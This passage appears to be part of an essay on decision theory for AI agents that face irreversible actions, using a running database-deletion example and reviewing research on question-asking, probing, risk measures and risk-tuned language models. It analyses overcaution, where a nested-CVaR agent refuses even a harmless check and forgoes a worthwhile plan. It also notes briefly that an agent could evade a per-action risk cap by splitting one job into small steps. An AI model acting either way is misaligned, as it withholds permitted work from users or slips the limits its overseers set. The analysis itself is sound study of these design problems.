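Let r be the probability that the second check merely repeats the first result, whichever database the connection leads to. With probability 1 − r it is a fresh, independent check. After one reassuring result, the second check is worth

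4.8 × (1 − r).

At r = 0.8, the check is worth slightly less than 1, so it is no longer justified. At r = 1, it is worth nothing, and asking the owner becomes the best choice in the example.

An agent that ignores the repetition may make a bad deletion as well as waste a check. For example, the agent that starts out 80% sure expects to gain 9.2 from deleting after two reassuring results that it treats as independent. But if it ran the same command twice and the second result only repeated the first, deleting has an expected value of −3.8.

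Getting a different kind of evidence is usually better than repeating a check. The server's name, the list of programs that log in to it and the owner's answer can all be wrong, but probably not for the same reason as the check. Likewise, if a language model gives the same answer to a question five times, all five answers may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

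Sometimes information arrives without any action by the agent, and the agent must choose between acting now and waiting for it. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, using the development of wild land as the standard example. The founding papers are *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974).

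The database example needs only a small change to show the argument. Suppose the agent has seen one reassuring check, so the chance of production is 0.6%. Keeping the copy for another day reduces the value of deleting it from 10 to 9. A report due overnight may name the server behind every connection. The agent's choices are worth:

| | Delete today | Wait until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| No report will come | 3.8 | 2.8 |
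| The report will come | 3.8 | 8.9 |

If no report is coming, waiting only delays the deletion, so the agent should delete today. If a report will arrive by tomorrow, the agent should wait, because it can then delete the target if it is a copy and leave it alone if it is production. Waiting remains the better choice unless the loss from a day's delay exceeds about 6.2. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule for investors, who should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information that would arrive.

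The restatement by Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, shows why this holds generally for all-or-nothing choices. Developing the land today has the same expected value whether or not information is coming, since nobody can act on the information afterwards. Preserving it today is worth

- max(E[preserve], E[develop]) in the second period if nothing new arrives, because the owner must choose on averages;
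- E[max(preserve, develop)] if the owner learns the facts first and then chooses.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, so the prospect of learning can make preservation more attractive but never less. This does not depend on risk aversion.

The difference between the two is the option value, which is 8.9 − 2.8 = 6.1 in the database example. The value of information is the difference between the best plan with the report and the best plan without it, which is 8.9 − 3.8 = 5.1. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as the value of information on condition that the agent has kept its options open, and show that it is always at least as large as the value of information. Environmental economists often call this quantity quasi-option value. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that option value in investment theory instead measures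 the net value of preservation under learning.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a partly hypothetical case. A remote tract in Mexico holds a wild relative of corn that breeders might use to create a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefit of developing the tract at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. Even so, the option value is $0.328 billion, so the tract should stay wild unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop the tract if development had any immediate advantage.

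The argument for waiting assumes that the information comes whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. This is true of an overnight report, but not of customer complaints about a deletion, which come only if the agent deletes something. If an agent can learn only by acting, it learns nothing by waiting, and it may do better to try the action on a small scale, such as on a single table that it has copied first.

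### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that an agent expecting better information should commit to less now when the choice is all-or-nothing, but not necessarily when it is choosing how much to commit.

His test uses the value J(x, ξ) that an agent can still obtain after choosing an amount x now and later reaching the belief ξ. The slope of J with respect to x is how much a little more x would help later. Better information raises the best x if this slope is a convex function of ξ, and lowers it if the slope is concave. If the slope is neither, better information can raise or lower the best x, depending on the details of the information.

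One of his models concerns a planner who can pave farmland but cannot unpave it. An extra acre left intact matters later only if the planner then wants to keep it, so its later value is either zero or a positive amount that varies in proportion to the planner's belief. That value is therefore a convex function of belief, which means that better information leads the planner to pave less now, as intuition suggests.

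Two other models in the paper give different results. In one, a household divides its wealth between saving and spending, which is permanent. The prospect of learning sooner does not always reduce spending. One reason is that a household that will soon know what it needs may require a smaller reserve until then. In the other, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more about it. The prospect of better information can lead the firm to buy more machines, because it can then expand further if the news is good. In the version of this model in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the result depends on how easily workers can replace machines, compared with how output grows with the size of the firm.

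Narain and colleagues dispute how often the cautious rule fails. They define the rule as favouring the choice that leaves the most flexibility later, which need not be the smallest permanent commitment. By that definition, the firm's case does not break the rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the rule holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

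An agent deciding whether to delete a database has a reason to wait if it expects to learn more soon. This simple result may not hold when the agent is choosing an amount, such as how much of a budget to spend or how many servers to reserve. For example, an agent that expects to learn more tomorrow may have good reason to make a non-refundable payment for extra backup space today, even though that payment is also permanent.

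### Letting a language model estimate the value of a question

The calculation needs a belief, a list of possible answers and a value for each outcome. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get the first two from the language model itself. Their agent works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. The program takes a small set of candidate questions, each with a fixed list of answers such as yes and no.
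3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be if each possibility were true. The program averages these estimates using the current belief.
4. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again.
5. The program computes the net value of each question from the formula above.
6. If the best net value is positive, the agent asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

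The researchers tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. The agent had to guess one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and buy products from a shopping site after the researchers had removed details from the request. They compared this agent with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each task and penalty per question, whereas the new agent needed no tuning. The new agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

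The comparison is demanding, since nobody could tune a threshold so well before deployment. Even so, no single confidence threshold suits decisions with different stakes. An agent that may lose 1,000 should be about 99% sure before deleting, but if the possible loss were 20, being 67% sure would be enough. In one illustration, with the same penalty per question, the value-of-information agent kept asking about a disease for several rounds after the threshold agent had stopped.

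It did worst when questions were expensive. These are its rewards with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost of asking, the best alternative was to ask nothing. The agent scored below zero, so it must have asked questions whose benefit was less than their cost. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe its adaptation to the cost as smooth and stable.

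Errors in the model's probabilities could produce this result. In a correct Bayesian calculation, the beliefs after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average out to the original belief. For the database check, 0.815 × 0.994 + 0.185 × 0.486 = 0.9. When a model simply states new probabilities after each imagined answer, they may not average out this way. If it says 0.999 after an imagined "no recent writes", the check appears to be worth 7.3 instead of 3.1, and the agent would give up far too much to run it. A program could detect the problem by computing the average and comparing it with the original belief.

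Dong and colleagues examined calibration by checking how often the possibility to which the model gave the highest probability was correct. The probabilities were reasonable for animals but less so for diseases. This check does not cover the small probabilities that matter most before a deletion, or the model's predictions of what people will answer. Their method also looks only one question ahead, so it has the same weakness as the one-step agent above. To isolate the decision of when to ask, the researchers supplied the questions in advance, whereas an agent on a live system has to think of the right question first.

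### Whether agents ask for the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the household planner Tru-POMDP) introduces a benchmark called Ask2Decide to measure this. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. It can learn the missing facts, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00", only by asking an operator.

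A program that solves such planning problems exactly, or nearly so for the two largest, computes how much each hidden fact matters. It first assigns every plan a loss, which is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The importance of a fact is then

Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

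If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. The formula uses the worse of the two cases and doesn't include probabilities, so a very unlikely fact can count as important. A value-of-information calculation would give such a fact less weight.

A fact can lower the best possible result and still have a Δ of 0 if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the blend. A fact's Δ also depends on what else the agent knows, as it did for the second database check. In one transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a Δ of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts.

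The benchmark's main control is what Tang and colleagues call a twin, a fact that sounds as important as a relevant one but doesn't change the best plan. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's return deadline is a similar deadline for vehicle 2. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

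To make the operator realistic, the researchers recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played that role. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator withheld the fact in only 7% of such replies. The researchers adjusted a simulated operator to behave more like the people and used it to test four models from 2026:

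| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

All four models planned much better when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they had not found out. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins, a small preference for the relevant facts. This preference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on these than on the smaller tasks, 11.2 per task, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

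The last column matters less for permanent actions. When a plan is rejected, the agent learns that something is wrong and can try again. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but recovered much of its loss this way. An agent that has deleted a database can't recover by making a second plan, so the loss on the first plan is the better guide for such actions.

The benchmark makes asking harder than it would be at work, because the operator refuses general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful colleague would answer. But this rule applies equally to relevant facts and twins, so it does not explain why the models barely distinguished between them. Each model ran each task only once, and Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing.

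An agent with a solver could make that distinction before asking by changing one assumption at a time, such as vehicle 1's return time, and checking whether the best plan changes. If it doesn't, the agent can postpone the question. Changing single assumptions is not always enough, because some, such as the ride limit, matter only in combination with others.

### Adding better ways to look

A value-of-information rule can only choose among the questions and checks on its list. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) use this limit as their main argument for treating evidence-gathering as a separate kind of action. They borrow a distinction from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is a pragmatic action because it changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube to see its other side is an epistemic action because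 it changes only what the solver knows.

They describe three ways to gather evidence, which the database agent could use like this:

- It can acquire evidence that it lacks, for example by asking the owner where the connection leads.
- It can transform evidence that it already has, for example by setting the table names behind the open connection beside those of the known production database.
- It can probe the system to create new evidence. If it has another, trusted route to the copy, it can write a harmless marker there and look for the marker through the open connection.

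The marker would almost completely settle the question, so it might be worth nearly 9 before subtracting its cost. A rule that covers only the "recent writes" check will never lead the agent to the marker, however accurate the rule's probabilities are.

Liu and colleagues present an argument without experiments. POMDP theory doesn't need a separate category for epistemic (information-gathering) actions, because it already treats looking as an action like any other. The case for the category is stronger in practice, because a developer who lists epistemic actions separately will notice when an agent has ten tools for changing a system and one for inspecting it. Calling an action epistemic does not make it safe, though, since even the marker test changes the copy. Liu and colleagues also note that nobody can tell an action's purpose from the tool call alone, and suggest that the agent record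 which decision is pending and what it expects to learn.

*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) provides experimental evidence on probing from a system called InfoSeeker. Before each attempt at the task, InfoSeeker prompts the language model to take actions purely to check its assumptions about how the environment works. The model then summarises what it learned, makes a plan and carries it out. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

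The researchers made five small text-based tasks and altered them so that the obvious assumptions were false. For example, a robot arm always landed slightly off target, a robot's "left" command moved it right, or paint tubes had the wrong labels. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker completed 80% of the altered arm tasks, and the best of four earlier methods completed 6%. The abstract reports this 74-point gain, which is the largest of many results. With GPT-4o on the same task, the figures were 22% and 12%. On the altered version of a task with several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best earlier method, slightly with Gemini and by a wide margin with GPT-4o (26% against 50%).

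Results on the altered single-stack task suggest that the probing itself helped. When Fang and Ke gave the earlier methods the same warning about uncertainty, the best of them completed only 28%, against 62% for InfoSeeker. In an ablation, a plain planner reached 42% after 310 steps, and adding the instruction to seek information raised this to 82%. Testing an assumption apparently helped much more than being told it might be false. However, the tasks are few and handmade, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

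InfoSeeker probes before every attempt without calculating whether a probe is worthwhile or safe. That does little harm when a wrong move wastes only a few steps. On a live system, the agent would have to limit its probes to actions it can undo.

The database agent can safely test one assumption, that production has a 5% chance of showing "no recent writes". It could run the read-only check on a known production database at various hours. If that database showed no recent writes more than about 7% of the time, a single check of the unknown connection would no longer be worth running. Above about 8%, a single reassuring result would not justify a deletion.

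### The cost of asking too much

Asking has a downside even when every answer is correct. Dong and colleagues tested agents that could ask a fixed number of questions. Allowing more questions improved results at first, then worsened them once the penalty for asking another question outweighed its benefit. The best number differed between tasks. The researchers applied the same penalty to every question, which they call a simplification. A person is probably more annoyed by the tenth interruption in an hour than by the first.

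Frequent questions may also make the answers less reliable, because people who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully. In the database example, the owner's answer is worth 7.9 if the owner is right 99% of the time and 3.6 at 95%. At 90% it is worth nothing on its own, because even "yes, that's the copy" would leave the agent with more than a 1% chance of deleting production. An agent that asks about every trivial step could therefore lose the benefit of asking about the deletion.

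## Choosing when a rare outcome is very bad

An agent that has finished gathering information and asking questions may still make a disastrous mistake. Under expected value, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. Some decision-makers want to give rare disasters more weight. Several rules do this, and they can lead to different choices from the same evidence.

### The break-even probability

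Let G be the gain from a correct deletion, L the loss from a wrong one, and p the probability that the connection leads to production. Deleting beats doing nothing if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means that

p < G/(G + L).

In the database example, this break-even probability is the threshold of about 1% used so far, or 0.99% more exactly.

Errors in the agent's estimate of p matter only if they put it on the wrong side of this line:

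| Agent's estimate | True probability | What the agent does | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | Deletes | 10.2 |
| 2% | 0.5% | Does nothing | 5.0 |
| 30% | 50% | Does nothing | 0 |

For this decision, the agent's probabilities need to be accurate near zero, but errors there barely affect general measures of calibration. Estimating 0.5% when the true probability is 2% adds only 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. Estimating 30% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.04, about 180 times as much, although that error doesn't change the decision. A developer who picks the model with the best overall Brier score may therefore pick one whose estimates of small risks are badly wrong.

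The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. After one reassuring check, the chance that the agent would be deleting production is 0.61%, and deleting is worthwhile only if that loss is below 1,620. If the owner puts the loss at 2,000, the agent should not delete on that evidence.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the expected value when α is 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses CVaR to model how people and animals plan around dangers.

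When there are only a few possible outcomes, the chosen fraction may include only part of one of them. A formula that handles this is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of {ν − E[max(0, ν − Z)]/α},

where Z is the result and ν is a trial cut-off between the bad tail and the rest. In practice, this means filling the chosen fraction from the worst outcome upwards. After one reassuring check, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.61% in which the agent deletes production and another 0.39% in which it deletes the copy. Their average is

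(0.61 × −1,000 + 0.39 × 10)/1 ≈ −610,

using unrounded probabilities. By this measure the agent should not delete, although the expected value is +3.8.

After two independent reassuring checks, the chance that the database is production is about 0.034%. The worst 1% of cases now averages a loss of about 25, but the worst 5% averages a gain of about 3. The decision therefore depends on which fraction the agent uses, and facts about the database don't determine that fraction. A third independent reassuring result would raise the average of the worst 1% to a gain of about 8, so a third check could change the decision even though it was worthless under expected value.

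When the agent is choosing between deleting and doing nothing, CVaR simply lowers the break-even probability. The agent should delete only if p is below α × 0.99%, which is about 0.05% at α = 5% and about 0.01% at α = 1%.

CVaR also provides a margin for error in the agent's probabilities. It equals the expected value the agent would calculate after raising its probabilities for bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1/α. At α = 1%, the factor is 100, which turns a 0.61% chance of production into 61% and again gives −610. An agent whose small probabilities may be 20 times too low could therefore use α = 5%. But CVaR doesn't protect against a danger the agent has given zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

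### A cap on the probability of disaster

A company might instead forbid any action with more than a 0.1% chance of destroying production, a rule planners call a chance constraint. The agent then chooses the allowed action with the highest expected value. Under this cap, the agent needs two reassuring checks before it can delete.

A cap is easy to explain and to write into a contract, but it doesn't account for the size of the disaster or how much the agent gains by taking the risk. The same 0.1% cap applies whether the loss is 1,000 or 1 million, unless someone sets a separate cap for each.

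The company must also specify whether the cap applies to each action or to all of them together. If the agent carries out 100 deletions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. To keep the total below 1%, the company would have to limit each deletion to about 0.01%. An agent could also get around a per-action cap by splitting one risky job into ten smaller steps that each pass.

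Value at risk, which is related to the cap and has long been used by banks, has a similar weakness. It is the result at the edge of the worst fraction of cases, not the average within that fraction. After one reassuring check, the value at risk for the worst 1% is a gain of 10, because production accounts for only 0.61% of cases. If the agent has two such deletions to make, with independent risks, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1.2%, and the value at risk of the pair is a loss of 990. Under this measure, two actions that each look safe can look disastrous together. Gagne and Dayan prefer CVaR partly because it avoids this inconsistency.

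### The worst plausible model

If the agent cannot rely on a single set of probabilities, it can calculate each action's expected value under several plausible models and choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose the initial chance of production could be from 5% to 20%, and the chance that production looks idle could be from 2% to 10%. In the worst combination, one reassuring check leaves a 2.7% chance of production, and deleting is worth about −17. Two independent reassuring checks leave a 0.3% chance, and deleting is worth about +6.9. The agent should therefore delete only after a second reassuring check.

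The result depends on which models the agent includes. If, under one model, the second check merely repeats the first, the worst value after two checks is again −17, however unlikely that model is. If, under another, the connection certainly leads to production, no amount of evidence will justify a deletion. So this rule replaces the problem of choosing a probability with the problem of deciding which models are plausible enough to include.

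*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes a close mathematical connection between worst-case planning and applying a risk measure at every step. The factor-of-100 interpretation of CVaR above is a simple example of this connection.

### Avoiding dead ends before saving money

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) compares two ways to plan for tasks with dead ends.

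One approach is to add a fixed penalty D for reaching a dead end and minimise the total expected cost. For example, a person who has a ticket for a concert in another city might choose a cheap flight with a risky connection, because missing the concert wastes only the ticket. Kolobov and colleagues found that a state with a small chance of success can have a higher expected cost than a dead end, because the agent incurs the cost of its attempts and then usually the penalty too. They therefore let the agent give up and accept the penalty D at any point.

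The other way is to treat failure as infinitely bad, as climbers planning an ascent of Everest might treat death. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs is useless. The planner instead finds the plans most likely to reach the goal, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost on the runs that succeed.

If the penalty for failure is too small, a planner may choose an action that often fails. In one example, an action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either. Kolobov and colleagues proved that above some finite penalty, planning always produces the same policies as it would with an infinite penalty. They know of no general method for finding that threshold, but a penalty of 500 was enough on all 21 of their test problems.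 Planning with it was at least ten times faster than planning with an infinite penalty.

In the database example, the best action under the infinite version depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal is to delete the copy, deleting at once is better because it succeeds 90% of the time, while doing nothing never succeeds. The agent would treat leaving a stale copy in place as no better than destroying production. If the goal is to finish with production intact, doing nothing always succeeds, so the agent will never delete anything while some risk remains. Neither result is what the user wants. The version with a single penalty has a related problem, since it gives the same penalty to giving up and to reaching a dead end. That suits a missed concert, but here giving up forgoes 10 and destroying production loses 1,000.

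Here are the decisions that each rule gives after independent checks, taking the goal in the last row to be keeping production intact:

| Rule | One reassuring check | Two reassuring checks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Delete (+3.8) | Delete (+9.7) |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Do nothing (−114) | Delete (+3) |
| CVaR, worst 1% | Do nothing (−610) | Do nothing (−25) |
| Cap of 0.1% | Do nothing | Delete |
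| Worst plausible model | Do nothing (−17) | Delete (+6.9) |
| Avoid dead ends first | Do nothing | Do nothing |

### Plans that the agent abandons halfway

A plan that is best by CVaR at the start may not be best by CVaR later. Suppose the agent considers running two checks and deleting only if both are reassuring. At the start, this plan has a 0.025% chance of destroying production and about a 27% chance of ending with no deletion. The worst 5% of outcomes therefore consists of the disasters and cases with no deletion, which score zero. These outcomes average −5 even before the cost of the checks, so by CVaR the agent should reject the plan and do nothing.

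But if both checks have come back reassuring, the worst 5% of outcomes average +3, and the agent should delete. Its preferences, model and required evidence are the same in both cases, yet a user who asks it to approve the whole plan in advance will get a different answer from one who asks at the final step.

This is called time inconsistency. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a decision-maker who considers one option riskier than another today, but knows that tomorrow, whatever happens, the second will look riskier. Critics regard this as irrational. It also blocks dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a problem backwards from its last step, because the best choice at a later step may not be part of the best plan overall. A cap on probability can have the same defect. With a cap of 0.03%, the two-check plan is acceptable at the start, when its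 risk is 0.025%, but forbidden once both results are in and the risk is 0.034%.

Gagne and Dayan give an example in which the agent becomes more cautious instead. The agent uses α = 10% and has a 90% chance of receiving 2 immediately. Otherwise it faces a second choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that has a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. At the start, planning to gamble gives a CVaR of 0.7, while planning to take the 0 gives a CVaR of 0. If the agent reaches the second choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0.

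One of two remedies is for the agent to commit to a plan at the start and stick to it. In this example, that means judging the second choice by its plain expected value, because all the outcomes still possible at that point already belong to the worst 10% of the original possibilities. The disadvantage, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, is that the right action then depends on how the agent reached its current situation. Two agents with the same belief may have to act differently, so the belief state no longer contains everything the agent needs to choose an action.

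The other remedy is nested CVaR. The agent starts at the last step, calculates the CVaR of each choice there, and treats the best of these numbers as the value of reaching that step. It then applies CVaR again at the step before, and so on back to the start:

value now = reward now + CVaR_α(value of the next step).

This is consistent, but taking the worst fraction of a worst fraction can make the agent extremely cautious. In a longer version of the same example, the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

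Gagne and Dayan also simulated the approaches on a grid. Reaching the right exit earned 3, reaching the left exit lost 2, and falling off the bottom lost 15. Moving right was twice as likely to make the agent slip downwards. At α = 18%, the committed agent kept heading right even in the row above the drop. The agent that recalculated ordinary CVaR at every step started right but turned back after slipping. The nested agent headed for the left exit from the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behaved more alike.

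Nested CVaR is meant to prevent reckless deletions, but it can also discourage an agent from gathering information, even through a harmless read-only check. In the database example with α = 5%, the first check has an 18.5% chance of a discouraging result, so that result makes up all of the worst 5% of outcomes. The agent therefore values the check as if a discouraging result were certain, and declines to run it because it carries a penalty of 1. It does nothing and gives up the two-check plan, whose expected value is 5.2.

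Expected value and pure worst-case choice do not have the consistency problem. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) attributes this to a mathematical property that lets a planner split the whole calculation into stages, which only averages and maximum-type measures have. But a consistent rule is not necessarily sensible, since even an extremely timid agent can be consistent. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), one can construct step-by-step risk measures that make a policy consistent as long as no other policy is uniformly better.

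### Whether to use a separate risk measure

An alternative is to keep using expected value but choose numbers that reflect how bad each loss would be. If destroying production would bankrupt the company, a loss of 1,000 was too low. Economists call the resulting quantity expected utility, where utility is a score for how good or bad an outcome is, including any dislike of large losses.

In the two-outcome example, an agent that uses expected value can reproduce any CVaR decision about the final deletion by changing the loss. CVaR with α = 5% gives the same break-even probability as expected value with a loss of 20,190. The owner can judge whether that loss is reasonable, because it means that losing production is as bad as missing about 2,000 chances to delete a stale copy, compared with 100 chances at the original loss of 1,000. Few people would notice that "use the worst 5%", which sounds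 like a modest precaution, in effect raises the loss twentyfold.

Under expected utility, free information also never has negative value, and the action planned for each check result is still the best one once that result is known. Expected utility suits repeated decisions too, because a company that runs thousands of agents will get close to the average result as long as their errors are independent.

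The case for separate risk measures is strongest when nobody can state the losses or probabilities with confidence. An owner may not know what customer trust is worth but still be able to say that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it is too high. An agent's probabilities near zero may be wrong by a large factor, and raising the loss to compensate treats the agent's error as a property of the database. A bankrupt company also has no later gains to offset its loss, although a defender of expected utility can reply that the loss should include the gains it will miss.

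Gagne and Dayan point out that CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures with its own axioms of rational choice, which replace one of the axioms behind expected utility. Its defenders can therefore argue that it expresses a coherent attitude to risk. But in a sequence of choices, they still have to commit to a plan in advance, accept the caution that nested CVaR produces, or tolerate changes of plan.

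For an agent making one irreversible decision, expected utility seems the better main rule, because it requires the owner to state how bad the loss would be. The other measures are useful for checking its answer. If deletion looks good by expected value but bad when the chance of hitting production is 20 times higher, the decision depends on a small probability that the agent may be unable to estimate. A cap works well as a limit the company sets on the combined actions of all its agents.

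### Language models' own attitudes to risk

Most developers give their agents none of these rules, so an agent's caution depends on whatever attitude to risk the model learned in training.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from 2025 with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between safe and volatile assets. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a choice. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to how bold the choices were. This separates a model that fails to notice a danger from one that notices it and goes ahead.

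Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious on the other two. The order was much less stable across tasks when the models were ranked by how sharply their caution increased as the danger rose. The models also showed a narrower range of attitudes to risk than the people did.

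The evidence for a stable attitude is limited. The perfect agreement appears only after the researchers leave out Grok 4. With all six models, the order on the drone task has a correlation of only 0.33 with the order on either of the other tasks, which is indistinguishable from chance for so few models. The models also rated the drone's danger after finishing the flight, so the flight may have shaped the rating instead of the other way round. The drone task involved a sequence of moves, but the medical task ended in a single rating after a series of observations.

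In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play poker in 30 sessions of 100 hands each. They measured how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the stakes in the first round of betting. When every player at the table was a copy of the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered roughly 18–23%. Against mixed opponents, four of the six models behaved much the same, but the boldest, GPT-5.4, and the most cautious, Gemini, became even more so.

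The researchers then increased the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced its betting the most. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed, perhaps because it was already playing few hands. Playing fewer hands is not necessarily wiser here, since players who wait also lose more chips to the higher forced bets.

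Poker is a sequence of decisions, but the measurements cover only the first round of each hand, and a player who loses chips may win them back. Neither study compared the models' choices with the best choice given the probabilities and stakes, so the results show how bold the models are but not whether they take too much risk. Neither experiment included a permanent action through a tool, so a developer should not assume that a model that is cautious about investments will also be cautious with a database.

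### Training a model to a chosen level of caution

Developers can also train a model to avoid bad outcomes. The usual method maximises the average reward, so many harmless responses can make up for a rare, very harmful one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximise CVaR instead. Earlier work trained each model for one fixed value of α, but this model takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it.

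During training, the program picks a prompt and a value of α and samples several responses. A small network estimates the reward that separates the worst fraction α of responses from the rest, and the update gives extra weight to those below that cut-off. Another small network turns α into a mixture of adjustments to the model's parameters. Training used α values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the researchers tested the model on values in between.

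On a task that scores how harmless a response is, with higher scores better, the CVaR at α = 20% was:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 |
| Original model with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 |
| Model trained only for α = 10% | 8.48 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 |
| Model trained only for α = 20% | 8.58 |

Stating a risk level in the prompt was far less effective than training. But on this task, the adjustable model hardly did better than the one trained only for α = 10% at any of the α values tested. Being able to adjust α mattered more when models had to write positive film reviews. At α = 80%, the model trained for α = 10% scored 0.79 and the adjustable one scored 0.90, although the results varied widely between runs.

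These figures come from a model with only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also tried models with 2.8 and 8 billion, which are still small by current standards. All the tests scored single written responses, not sequences of actions. The smallest fraction of worst responses used in training was 10%, whereas the database decision depends on dangers with probabilities well below 1%. A model that behaves well on average in its worst 10% of responses may still do something terrible once in a thousand responses.

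### Acting only when the error rate is under control

Another approach leaves the model alone and blocks its less reliable outputs. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a program that decides whether to release each answer from a specialised model, such as one that answers clinical questions in a hospital. The user sets a maximum error rate for released answers. The program works like this:

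1. The model answers the same question five times. The program takes the most common answer and uses the level of agreement as a measure of confidence.
2. A fixed check, such as comparison with a known correct answer, shows whether the answer was right.
3. For each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, the program keeps a running score of the answers that the threshold would have released. Correct answers raise the score slightly and wrong ones lower it sharply. With a 5% target, one wrong answer counts as much as 19 correct ones.
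4. If a threshold's error rate is really above the target, its score is unlikely ever to become high. The program approves a threshold only when its score passes a set level.
5. The program releases new answers using the most permissive approved threshold. If it has approved none, it releases nothing.

The guarantee applies throughout the program's use, not just on average at the end, and it does not require the questions to arrive in random order. However, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the program releases more answers. In 480 simulated streams of questions from eight benchmarks, the error rate never exceeded the target.

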